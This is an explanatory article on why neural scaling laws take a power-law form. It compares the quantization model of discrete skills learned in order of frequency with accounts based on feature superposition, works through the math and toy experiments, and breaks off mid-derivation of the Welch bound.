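# Explaining Neural Scaling Laws from Discrete Skills and Superposition

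## Neural scaling laws and what a theory of them must explain

Neural scaling laws are empirical rules that relate a neural network's error to the resources that go into it. The main ones are the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the network (N), the amount of training data (D, counted for language models in tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and the amount of arithmetic used in training (compute, C). When one of these grows and the others are plentiful, the error on unseen text falls along a smooth, simple curve, which is reliable enough that developers use it to decide how large a model to train. Nobody has settled why the curve has that shape. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the reason "remains unclear" for the standard loss of language models, and explanations developed for other measures of error do not carry over easily.

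### Loss, exponent and coefficient

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it assigns probability p to the token that does come next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this loss over a large body of test text, measured in nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 9%.

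Even a perfect model would not reach zero, because a sentence can usually go on in more than one way. What remains is the irreducible loss, L0. A scaling law describes how the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as some resource x grows:

$$L = \frac{c}{x^{a}} + L_0$$

This is a power law. Every doubling of x multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, $2^{-a}$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(L - L_0) = \ln c - a \ln x$, so a log-log plot of the reducible loss is a straight line with steepness a and a height set by c. A training method that lowers c shifts the line down and saves the same proportion of resources at every scale, whereas one that raises a makes the line steeper, so the saving grows as models grow.

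L0 is never observed directly, so researchers have to estimate it along with a and c. Some published fits leave it out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that omitting L0 can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, so exponents from different papers are comparable only if the fits treat L0 the same way.

### The laws as first published

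Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were not the bottleneck. The exponents below come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

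| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss per doubling | Growth needed for a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 5.1% | 4.0 times |
| Tokens (D) | 0.095 | 6.4% | 3.0 times |
| Compute (C), optimally divided | 0.050 | 3.4% | 8.2 times |

The fitted law for parameters, $L = (8.8 \times 10^{13}/N)^{0.076}$, illustrates the first row. It predicts a loss of about 2.50 nats for a model with 500 million parameters. Doubling the model to a billion parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} = 0.949$, which lowers it by about 5% to 2.38 nats. The typical probability of the right token rises from 8.2% to 9.3%. This improvement is small for a doubling, but it was much the same at every model size tested.

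The formula has no term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off above zero, since natural language has some entropy, but they saw no sign that their models were getting near that limit. They were interested in the exponents and attached no fundamental meaning to the constant $8.8 \times 10^{13}$, which depends on the tokenization.

They also found that a transformer's shape (its width and depth) hardly affected its loss when N was held fixed. A transformer passes a list of m numbers for each token, its hidden state, through ℓ successive layers. The width is m, the depth is ℓ, and N is roughly $12 \ell m^2$. A model with 6 layers and width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and width 1,600. A theory that derives the loss from width has to explain why such a large change in width had so little effect.

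The fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each update shrinks over training. The earlier team had used one schedule length for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Barkeshli and colleagues later reproduced the gap by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters, the tables of token vectors that the 2020 paper had left out.

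Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in an additive law:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 nats represent the entropy of text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third for stopping after D tokens. The law explains why the team thought existing models were too large for their data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a parameter term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25, for a total of 1.99 nats. Chinchilla, which the team trained with the same compute budget, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94 nats. Chinchilla later beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

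The parameter exponent is 0.076 in the 2020 law and 0.34 in the 2022 law. Much of the difference comes from how the laws treat the loss floor. The 2020 exponent describes the whole loss, including the floor, while the 2022 exponent describes only the parameter term, which has become a small part of the loss. At Chinchilla's size, doubling N reduces the parameter term by 21% but the total loss by less than 1%.

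A later refit of the same data showed that the constants are less precisely known than reported, but textbooks still give the practical rule that came out of this work, about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run therefore train a small one on far more tokens than the rule recommends.

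### Features, circuits and superposition

Theories meant to derive these laws involve what a network has learned, although the laws themselves do not. The theories' vocabulary comes from interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained networks.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identified features with directions in a space that has one axis per neuron in a layer. The layer's activity is a point in this space, and the point's distance along a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found units that respond to curves at one orientation and others that respond to dog heads in any pose. The evidence for the curve units is fairly good. When the researchers rotated an image, one unit's response weakened as its neighbour's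 grew, and weights that they set by hand reproduced much of the units' behaviour. They still called their general claims about networks "deliberately speculative", and there is no fully satisfactory definition of a feature.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One car detector in InceptionV1 combines wheel features at the bottom of its input area with car-window features at the top. The dog-head circuit has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. These pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either. Circuits are the obvious candidate for how a network would represent learned skills, although finding some circuits does not prove that everything a network learns is organized into them.

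Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Olah and colleagues found it when they traced the car detector into the next layer, where its signal was spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then produced it deliberately in very small networks. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore represent many more than m features if their directions overlap slightly.

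A simple example of superposition uses three arrows of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Each arrow represents a feature, and the read-out of a feature is the dot product of its arrow with the current state. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its read-out is 1 and the other two are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so the plane stores three features without error. When the first two features are active together, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every read-out is 0. The scheme therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found this in experiments with five features and two dimensions. Their network stored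 only the two most important features when features were dense, but stored all five, as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

### What a theory has to account for

The best-established fact is that average loss falls smoothly with scale. Kaplan and colleagues followed the trend over more than six orders of magnitude and saw no deviation at the upper end. A theory has to predict a power law over that range, preferably with the right exponent, and not just some smooth decline.

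Average performance improves smoothly with scale, but individual abilities can appear suddenly. Models may fail at a task across a wide range of sizes and then succeed at it when slightly larger, though researchers dispute how much of this suddenness comes from how they score the tests. The two observations are compatible if the average combines a very large number of small jumps at different scales. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to explain both on that basis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*.

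The third fact is that exponents are similar across model families, though the evidence for this is more mixed. In the 2020 experiments, models trained on web pages showed nearly the same exponent on books and Wikipedia. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of openly available language models and found that loss fell with width m roughly as 1/m, an exponent near 1. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and computer code and again found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. This is weaker evidence for similar exponents than it seems, because the best division of compute depends only on the ratio of the parameter and data exponents, and both could change while the ratio stayed the same. Barkeshli and colleagues changed the parameter exponent by training on artificial text of decreasing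 complexity, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The claim that exponents are similar is therefore safest for ordinary language models trained on ordinary text.

The competing answers are these:

- Michaud and colleagues treat the loss as a sum over discrete skills, called quanta, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful, so that a power law in the frequencies becomes a power law in the loss.
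- Liu and colleagues trace the loss to interference between features in superposition, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m for geometric reasons and largely regardless of the frequencies.
- A related proposal gives width, depth and training time a separate term each, with fixed exponents that do not depend on the data.
- An older group of theories, mostly worked out for linear models and their relatives, derives the exponents from statistical or geometric regularities in the data.

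The explanations differ in what a developer could change to improve scaling. If the frequencies of skills set the exponent, a different selection of training data might raise it. If the geometry of overlapping features sets it, better data would mostly lower the coefficient, and the developer would have to change the architecture to get a steeper curve. Liu and colleagues expect their account to lead to training strategies and architectures that need less compute. Barkeshli and colleagues make the more general point that if we knew what sets the exponents, we might also know how far we can raise them.

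Small changes in a scaling exponent greatly change the compute needed to reach a given loss. Under the 2020 compute law, which has an exponent of 0.050, cutting loss by 10% takes 8.2 times the compute, and a second 10% cut brings the total to 68 times. With an exponent of 0.060, the figures would be 5.8 and 34. A method that lowered the coefficient by 10% would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 8.2 at any scale, whereas the reduction from a larger exponent grows with scale. The standard for a useful theory is fairly high because curve-fitting alone has already produced better models. Without any account of features or skills, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train a model a quarter of its size that performed better.

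## Loss as a sum of discrete skills learned in order of frequency

Different pieces of text call for very different knowledge. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", a network has to be able to add, and to continue a conversation between two physicists it has to know some physics. Michaud and colleagues start from examples like these. They named the quanta of their quantization model after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. (Engineers also use "quantization" for storing numbers at low precision, which is unrelated.)

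### The three hypotheses

The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Discreteness: many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Order: some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural ranking. A well-trained network learns them in that order, and scaling it up takes it further down the list.
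3. Power-law frequencies: the share of examples on which a quantum is useful falls as a power of its rank.

The model is attractive mainly because one mechanism can explain both the smooth fall in average loss and the sudden appearance of abilities. Most quanta matter on so few examples that learning one barely changes the average, but performance on a test of that skill alone would jump. Performance on a test that draws on quanta from many parts of the frequency ranking would improve gradually. The model also suggests that someone who could estimate how often a future ability would help predict the training text could forecast the scale at which it should appear.

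Each hypothesis has some support from outside the theory. Interpretability researchers had already seen one kind of circuit, the induction head, form abruptly during training. Gradient descent should learn frequent skills first, since a skill that matters on more examples gets a stronger training signal. Frequencies in language often follow power laws, and word counts are the standard example.

The third hypothesis is also the source of the theory's power law, so to some extent the theory explains one power law by assuming another. This is still progress if the frequencies can be checked separately, but nobody has a list of the quanta whose frequencies would need to be counted. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that *everything* a network learns is discrete.

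### From frequencies to loss

Let $p_k$ be the use frequency of the quantum with rank k. The power-law hypothesis gives

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where dividing by ζ makes the frequencies add up to 1 and α is greater than zero.

The derivation needs two simplifying assumptions. First, every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum, so the average loss is a sum over quanta weighted by $p_k$. Second, learning a quantum lowers the loss on each example that depends on it from $b$ to $a$, and these values are the same for all quanta. The most useful quanta are therefore the most frequent ones.

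Suppose the network has learned n quanta. By the order hypothesis, these are the first n in the ranking, so the loss is

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of everything the network has yet to learn. For large n an integral approximates that sum well:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

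which gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a scaling law with n as the resource, a as the irreducible loss and α as the exponent. The frequencies fall with exponent α + 1 and the loss with exponent α, because the loss depends on the summed frequencies of all the skills not yet learned, and that sum shrinks more slowly than its individual terms.

With α = 0.4, the first quantum matters on 32% of examples and the tenth on 1.3%. Under the formula, 32% of the original reducible loss remains after 10 quanta, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. After 1,000 quanta, learning one more lowers the remaining reducible loss by a fraction α/n, or 0.04%, which would be too small to notice in the average loss.

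The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that a and b are the same for all quanta. Michaud and colleagues consider a network that can only guess a token from its overall frequency until it learns the right quantum. Its loss on such a token starts at $-\ln p_k$, which is higher for rarer quanta, and falls to zero when it learns the quantum. The reducible loss has an extra term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\ln n$, so it is only approximately a power law, and its exponent approaches α slowly. If learning a quantum instead multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, the exponent is exactly α again.

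### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

Nobody can count quanta directly, so the theory needs a further assumption for each resource about how many quanta a model can learn with a given amount of it.

For parameter scaling, every quantum is assumed to take up the same capacity, κ parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/κ quanta, and replacing n by N/κ gives a reducible loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. If the number of parameters a quantum needs instead grew in proportion to its rank, learning n quanta would take a number of parameters proportional to n², and the exponent would be α/2.

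For data, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Michaud and colleagues point to a precedent in small algorithmic tasks, where networks generalize only once the training set passes a certain size. A training set of D samples contains about $D p_k$ examples of quantum k, so the last quantum that the network can learn is the one for which $D p_n = \tau$. Solving for n gives

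$$n = \left(\frac{D}{\tau\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

and so a reducible loss proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. This exponent is smaller than the one for parameters because rare quanta cost no more parameters than common ones but need far more data. With α = 0.4, it takes almost 16,000 times as much data to collect τ examples of the thousandth quantum as of the first.

The argument for training steps applies when the network sees each example only once, so training length is the limit. The time to learn quantum k is assumed to be proportional to $1/p_k$, because a quantum used half as often gets half the training signal per step. If the first quantum takes $s_1$ steps, the nth takes $s_1 n^{\alpha+1}$. The network therefore learns $(S/s_1)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta in S steps, and the loss exponent is again α/(α+1).

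| Resource | Added assumption | Quanta learned | Exponent of the loss | Exponent at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | Every quantum takes the same capacity | ∝ N | α | 0.40 |
| Data (D) | Every quantum needs τ examples in the training set | ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |
| Steps (S) | Learning time is proportional to 1/p_k | ∝ S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |

At α = 0.4, doubling the parameters cuts the reducible loss by 24%, and doubling the data cuts it by 18%. The formulas also imply that if the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent must be α/(α+1), so the theory makes a testable prediction even where α is unknown.

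It is less clear what happens when parameters and data are both scarce. In the original model, each sets its own cap on the number of quanta, and the lower cap applies. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) turns this into an explicit procedure in which tasks can require different numbers of parameters. A task is learnable if the data contain enough relevant examples, and an idealized learner works through the learnable tasks in order of frequency until it runs out of parameters. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more from the same data, so a developer can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of the other, but their model leaves this out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the hard cap with a formula that passes smoothly between the two limits. The formula is reasonable, but the quantization model doesn't imply this particular one, since its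 derivations cover only one scarce resource at a time.

### Hutter's model and the threshold of one example

The data part of the argument is older than the quantization model. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner that could reproduce the data exponents of deep networks. In standard statistical models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the error usually falls as $D^{-1/2}$ or $D^{-1}$, depending on the error measure, but the exponents reported for large networks were below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that any explanation would need data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

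In his model each example has a single feature, and the feature fixes the correct label. Feature i turns up with probability $\theta_i$. The learner keeps a table of every feature it has met along with its label. It answers correctly if the feature is in the table and makes an error if the feature is new. The expected error after D examples is

$$E_D = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^D$$

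because $(1-\theta_i)^D$ is the chance that feature i has not come up so far and $\theta_i$ is the chance that it comes up next.

If $\theta_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the error falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is the data law of the quantization model with τ = 1. This is because after D examples, the learner has probably seen all the features with a probability well above 1/D, up to a rank $n$ of about $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The features beyond that rank have a total probability proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, or about $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Fits to simulated data gave exponents close to the predicted 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1.

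Hutter also tried other frequency distributions. With a finite number of equally common features, the error falls exponentially. When feature frequency falls exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, a much steeper power law than deep networks show. So in this model, a power-law learning curve is evidence of a heavy tail of rare features only when its exponent is well below 1.

He also tested the idea on real text, using the first 20,469 words of a book and a task in which the learner memorizes a label for each distinct word. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first. With more data, the error fell faster than the power law predicted, because the learner eventually runs out of new words.

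A threshold of one example produces noisy curves because the error on the next example in a single run is either 0 or 1. A curve appears only after averaging over many runs or over time. Michaud and colleagues note that a threshold much larger than one reduces this noise. The time of a feature's thousandth appearance is fairly predictable, unlike that of its first, which is largely luck.

Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believed it captured a true reason for data scaling. The model has no counterpart to network size, and its learner never generalizes from one feature to another. Its result also depends on the assumption that a single feature determines the label. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts this assumption with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial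 dataset in which nested rules generate each example and the learning curve is S-shaped.

### The multitask sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues extended the argument to parameters and training steps, then tested the theory on a neural network. For the test, they designed a dataset called multitask sparse parity, in which the skills and their frequencies are known.

Each input is a string of zeros and ones made up of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it indicates which subtask to perform. The task bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the right answer is the parity of that subset, which is 0 if the subset contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number.

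A small version might have three control bits and eight task bits. In the input 010 10110010, the second control bit is on, so the network has to perform subtask 2. If that subtask uses task bits 1, 4 and 6, their values are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, an even number, so the answer is 0. If subtask 1 uses bits 3, 4 and 7, then turning on the first control bit instead, with the same task bits, would give the values 1, 1 and 1. These add up to 3, an odd number, so the answer would be 1. The network has to learn from examples which bits each subtask uses.

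Parity is well suited to modeling discrete skills because knowing only two of the three relevant bits allows predictions no better than chance. Each subtask also has its own control bit, so every example is monogenic, meaning it depends on a single skill.

The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each using 3 of the 100 task bits, which allows 161,700 possible subsets. The frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask accounted for about 35% of examples and the rarest for about 1 in 17,000. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. To study width and training time, the researchers drew fresh batches of 20,000 examples for up to 200,000 steps. To study data, they reused fixed training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

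On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. The results for data and width were similar. Each subtask had a rough scale below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. The width results were noisier, possibly because the random initial weights influenced which subtasks a small network learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that, in a newer version of the task, the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median subtask.

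The curves looked like power laws for every α that the researchers tried, but the exponents did not match the formulas precisely:

- With α = 0.4 the exponent for training steps should have been 0.29, and it came out at about 0.45. The learning time for a subtask was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ and not to $p_k^{-1}$, so the network learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes.
- The data exponent was well above α/(α+1) when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspected their stopping rule, which ended a run at its lowest mean test loss, before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. When they included subtasks that the network learned later, the number of subtasks grew approximately as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as predicted.
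- The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suggested that a network's size might affect how easily it trains as well as how much it can hold.

The discrepancy in learning times explains only part of the discrepancy in steps. Replacing 1 with 0.81 in the derivation changes the predicted exponent from α/(α+1) to α/(0.81(α+1)). For α = 0.4, this raises the prediction from 0.29 to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap to 0.45.

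The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can work in a neural network. The researchers chose the frequencies and the all-or-nothing subtasks, but they did not force the network to learn one subtask abruptly while leaving another untouched, or to follow the order of frequency. The experiment is not evidence that natural language consists of such subtasks; that has to be tested on real language models. The exponent given by the formula for steps can be off by half even on a dataset with known frequencies, so an estimate of α from a language model's training curve should have wide error bars.

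### An exactly solvable version

The quantization model assumes that learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$ and does not derive this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply the missing derivation for a simplified network. They give the network the correct parity function $g_k$ for each subtask in advance, so that it only has to learn how strongly to use each one:

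$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are adjustable parameters, which stand for two successive layers of a real network. Their product $R_k = a_k b_k$ is the strength of skill k. It starts close to zero and should end at a target value, S\* say. Each input involves only one skill, so the skills do not affect each other's training. With squared error and very small training steps, the strength obeys

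$$\frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(S^* - R_k)$$

where η is the learning rate.

This is the equation for logistic growth. While the strength $R_k$ is tiny, it grows slowly, and the loss on that skill stays flat. Because $R_k$ is a product of two parameters, growth in one speeds up growth in the other, and $R_k$ rises quickly until it levels off near the target. With a single parameter per skill, progress would be fastest at the start and there would be no initial plateau.

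The frequency $p_k$ appears in the equation only as a multiplier of time. All skills that start from the same strength therefore follow the same S-shaped curve, stretched in time by a factor of $1/p_k$, as assumed in the quantization model. Adding up the losses gives the exponent α/(α+1) for training time. This holds even if several rare skills are partly learned at the same time. The exponents for data and parameters also match those of Michaud and colleagues. Because the parity functions are built in, a single example is enough to learn a skill, as in Hutter's model.

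Nam and colleagues also derive an exponent for compute, which they define as the number of skills in the network multiplied by training time. Compute is wasted if the network includes skills it has no time to learn, or if training continues after it has learned all the skills it has room for. A network with room for N skills should therefore train just long enough to learn skill N, which takes time proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$. Compute is then proportional to $N^{\alpha+2}$, and the loss falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2), or −0.17 for α = 0.4. For small α, model size and training time should grow at nearly the same rate, which is close to the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

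A real network has to learn the parity functions itself, so the researchers added a correction for each resource and fitted it to a two-layer network learning a single skill. The fit stretched training time by a factor of 22, and the network needed about 800 examples to learn the skill and used about four hidden neurons to express it. They then trained networks on five skills with α = 0.6. Without further fitting, the corrected model predicted fairly well when each skill would emerge as training time, data or width increased. In a transformer with α = 0.9, the time at which a skill emerged was proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$, as the equation implies.

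That last result differs from the power of 0.81 in the earlier experiment, but the two teams timed different stages of learning. Nam and colleagues recorded when a skill reached 5% of its full strength, while Michaud and colleagues recorded when the network had almost finished learning a subtask. They also used different loss functions and very different numbers of skills.

The solvable model gives another reason why the measured exponent for steps was too high. The formula α/(α+1) assumes infinitely many skills. With a finite number, the loss falls faster than the formula predicts because the tail of unlearned skills is finite. Nam and colleagues derive a correction for this, which for 500 skills and α = 0.4 makes the curve about a third steeper by the time the loss has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. This is only a rough guide, because their correction is for squared error and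 the parity experiment used cross-entropy. Together with the faster learning of rare subtasks, though, it could account for most of the gap between the measured and predicted exponents.

Real networks also took longer to perfect a skill than the model predicts, because several neurons contributed to it and some were slow. They needed more examples than predicted before showing any progress on a rare skill. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a handful of such examples as noise in the more common skills. The model also starts with the parity functions in place, so it doesn't explain how a network learns which bits matter, arguably the hard part of the task.

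### What happens if a network misses some quanta

In some of Nam and colleagues' runs, a small network used its neurons for a rarer skill and left out a more common one. This violates the order hypothesis, but the model's formulas show that a few omissions need not destroy the power law. Suppose a network learns the quanta in order, except for every Mth one, which it can never learn.

The missing quanta have ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on. Their total use frequency is

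$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_{jM} = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(jM)^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

since the sum over j is ζ(α+1) again and cancels. The loss on these examples stays at b however large the network gets, so the floor rises from a to $a + (b-a)M^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

The rest of the loss comes from quanta that the network can learn but hasn't reached yet. Once it has worked through the ranking up to n, these are a fraction 1 − 1/M of the tail, which contributes

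$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The network has learned n(1 − 1/M) quanta by then, a fixed proportion of n, so this part of the loss is still a power law with exponent α in the number of quanta learned. The conversions to parameters, data and steps work as before. The omissions raise the loss floor and slightly lower the coefficient.

With α = 0.4 and every tenth quantum missing, the floor rises by 4% of the original reducible loss. The increase is less than a tenth because the network still has the first nine quanta, which account for most of the use. The damage is hard to see at first. If a is zero, the loss at 100 quanta is 17% higher than that of a complete network that has learned the same number. At 10,000 quanta it is 2.8 times as high, because the raised floor then makes up most of the remaining loss.

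A researcher who fitted a power law between those two points without a floor would get an exponent of 0.21 and might conclude that the network was learning from a different distribution of skills. With a floor, the fit would give the correct exponent of 0.40 but would not show which skills were missing, so two networks with the same exponent can still differ in what they are able to learn.

*Olmo Hybrid* uses the quantization model to argue that architectures able to express more tasks should scale better. If the tasks an architecture can't express are spread evenly through the frequency ranking, as every Mth quantum is, a more expressive architecture would have a lower loss floor but the same scaling exponent.

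## Loss as interference between features in superposition

In the quantization model, the loss comes from skills that the network has not learned. Liu and colleagues consider a network that stores every feature in its data by letting features overlap. Its loss comes from interference between these features and falls with width, because a larger space allows smaller overlaps. A language model seems closer to this case, since it has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and an unknown number of more abstract features, in a hidden state of at most a few thousand dimensions.

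### The toy model

Liu and colleagues study the idea in a small network adapted from Elhage and colleagues. The network takes a list of n numbers, compresses it into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the list. (In this section n counts the features in the data, not the quanta that a network has learned.)

Each input number is the strength of one feature. Feature k is active with probability $p_k$. Its strength is a random value between 0 and 2 when it is active, and 0 otherwise. The expected number of active features per input, $E = \sum_k p_k$, was 1 in the main experiments, so the inputs were very sparse.

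The network gives feature k a vector $W_k$ with m entries. It adds up the vectors of the active features, weighted by their strengths, to form a hidden state h. To read feature k back, it takes the dot product of h with the same vector, adds an adjustable constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU:

$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k W_k, \qquad y_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

The loss is the squared difference between $y_k$ and $x_k$, summed over features and averaged over inputs. In a purely linear network, interference would add more loss than representing the extra features would remove. A ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too.

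Elhage and colleagues had shown that sparse data lead a network into superposition. Liu and colleagues wanted to compare scaling with and without superposition on the same data, so they controlled it with weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to almost nothing, and the network represented only about m features. To increase superposition, they reversed the procedure and nudged every vector towards length 1, which kept all n features represented. Vector lengths clustered near 0 or near 1, so the represented features were easy to count. This method worked at every width and for every frequency distribution they tried.

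Their main set of runs had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. A second set had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

### Weak superposition and the sum over quanta

In the ideal case of weak superposition, the network gives the m most frequent features perpendicular directions, reads them back without error and ignores the rest. The best it can do for an ignored feature is to output the feature's average value, which is $p_k$. The remaining error is the variance of the feature, $\tfrac{4}{3}p_k - p_k^2$. The second term is negligible for rare features, so

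$$L \approx \frac{4}{3} \sum_{k=m+1}^{n} p_k$$

This is the sum from the quantization model, with the width m in place of the number of quanta learned. The loss on a feature is 4/3 before the network represents it and 0 afterwards. If frequencies fall with rank k as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha > 0$, and n is much larger than m, the sum is proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. Liu and colleagues call this "power law in, power law out". In the nine settings closest to the ideal case, the fitted exponents were close to α. When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss did not follow a power law.

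In this account width sets the number of items, whereas Michaud and colleagues' quantization model assumes that parameter count does. The two assumptions are equivalent in the toy network, where parameter count is proportional to width for a fixed number of features. In a transformer with depth $\ell$ and width $m$, the parameter count N is roughly $12\ell m^2$, so doubling the number of items at constant depth takes four times the parameters, and the loss would fall as $N^{-\alpha/2}$. Developers usually increase depth along with width. By the researchers' fit, N grew as $m^{2.52}$ in the Chinchilla models, which would make the exponent about 0.4α. The α inferred from a parameter exponent therefore depends on which count limits the network. An exponent of 0.34 would imply an α of 0.86 if the limit is width, but 0.34 if it is parameter count.

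### A lower bound on overlaps

In strong superposition, the network represents all n features. Suppose only feature j is active, with strength v. The output for every other feature k should be 0, but before the ReLU it is $v\,W_k \cdot W_j + b_k$. The loss therefore depends on how small the network can make the overlaps $W_k \cdot W_j$, and geometry limits this.

Take n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, and let G be the n × n table of all their dot products. G has ones on its diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Lloyd Welch published the bound in 1974, and it follows from a few facts about G:

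1. The vectors span at most m dimensions, so G has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. None is negative, and their sum equals the sum of the diagonal, which is n.
2. For a given sum, the sum of squares is smallest when all m eigenvalues are equal. Each is then n/m, so the sum of squared eigenvalues is at least $m(n/m)^2 = n^2/m$.
3. The sum of squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes n of this, so the squared overlaps add up to at least $n^2/m - n$.
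4. There are n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal. Dividing by this number gives a lower bound on the mean squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the mean.

The result is

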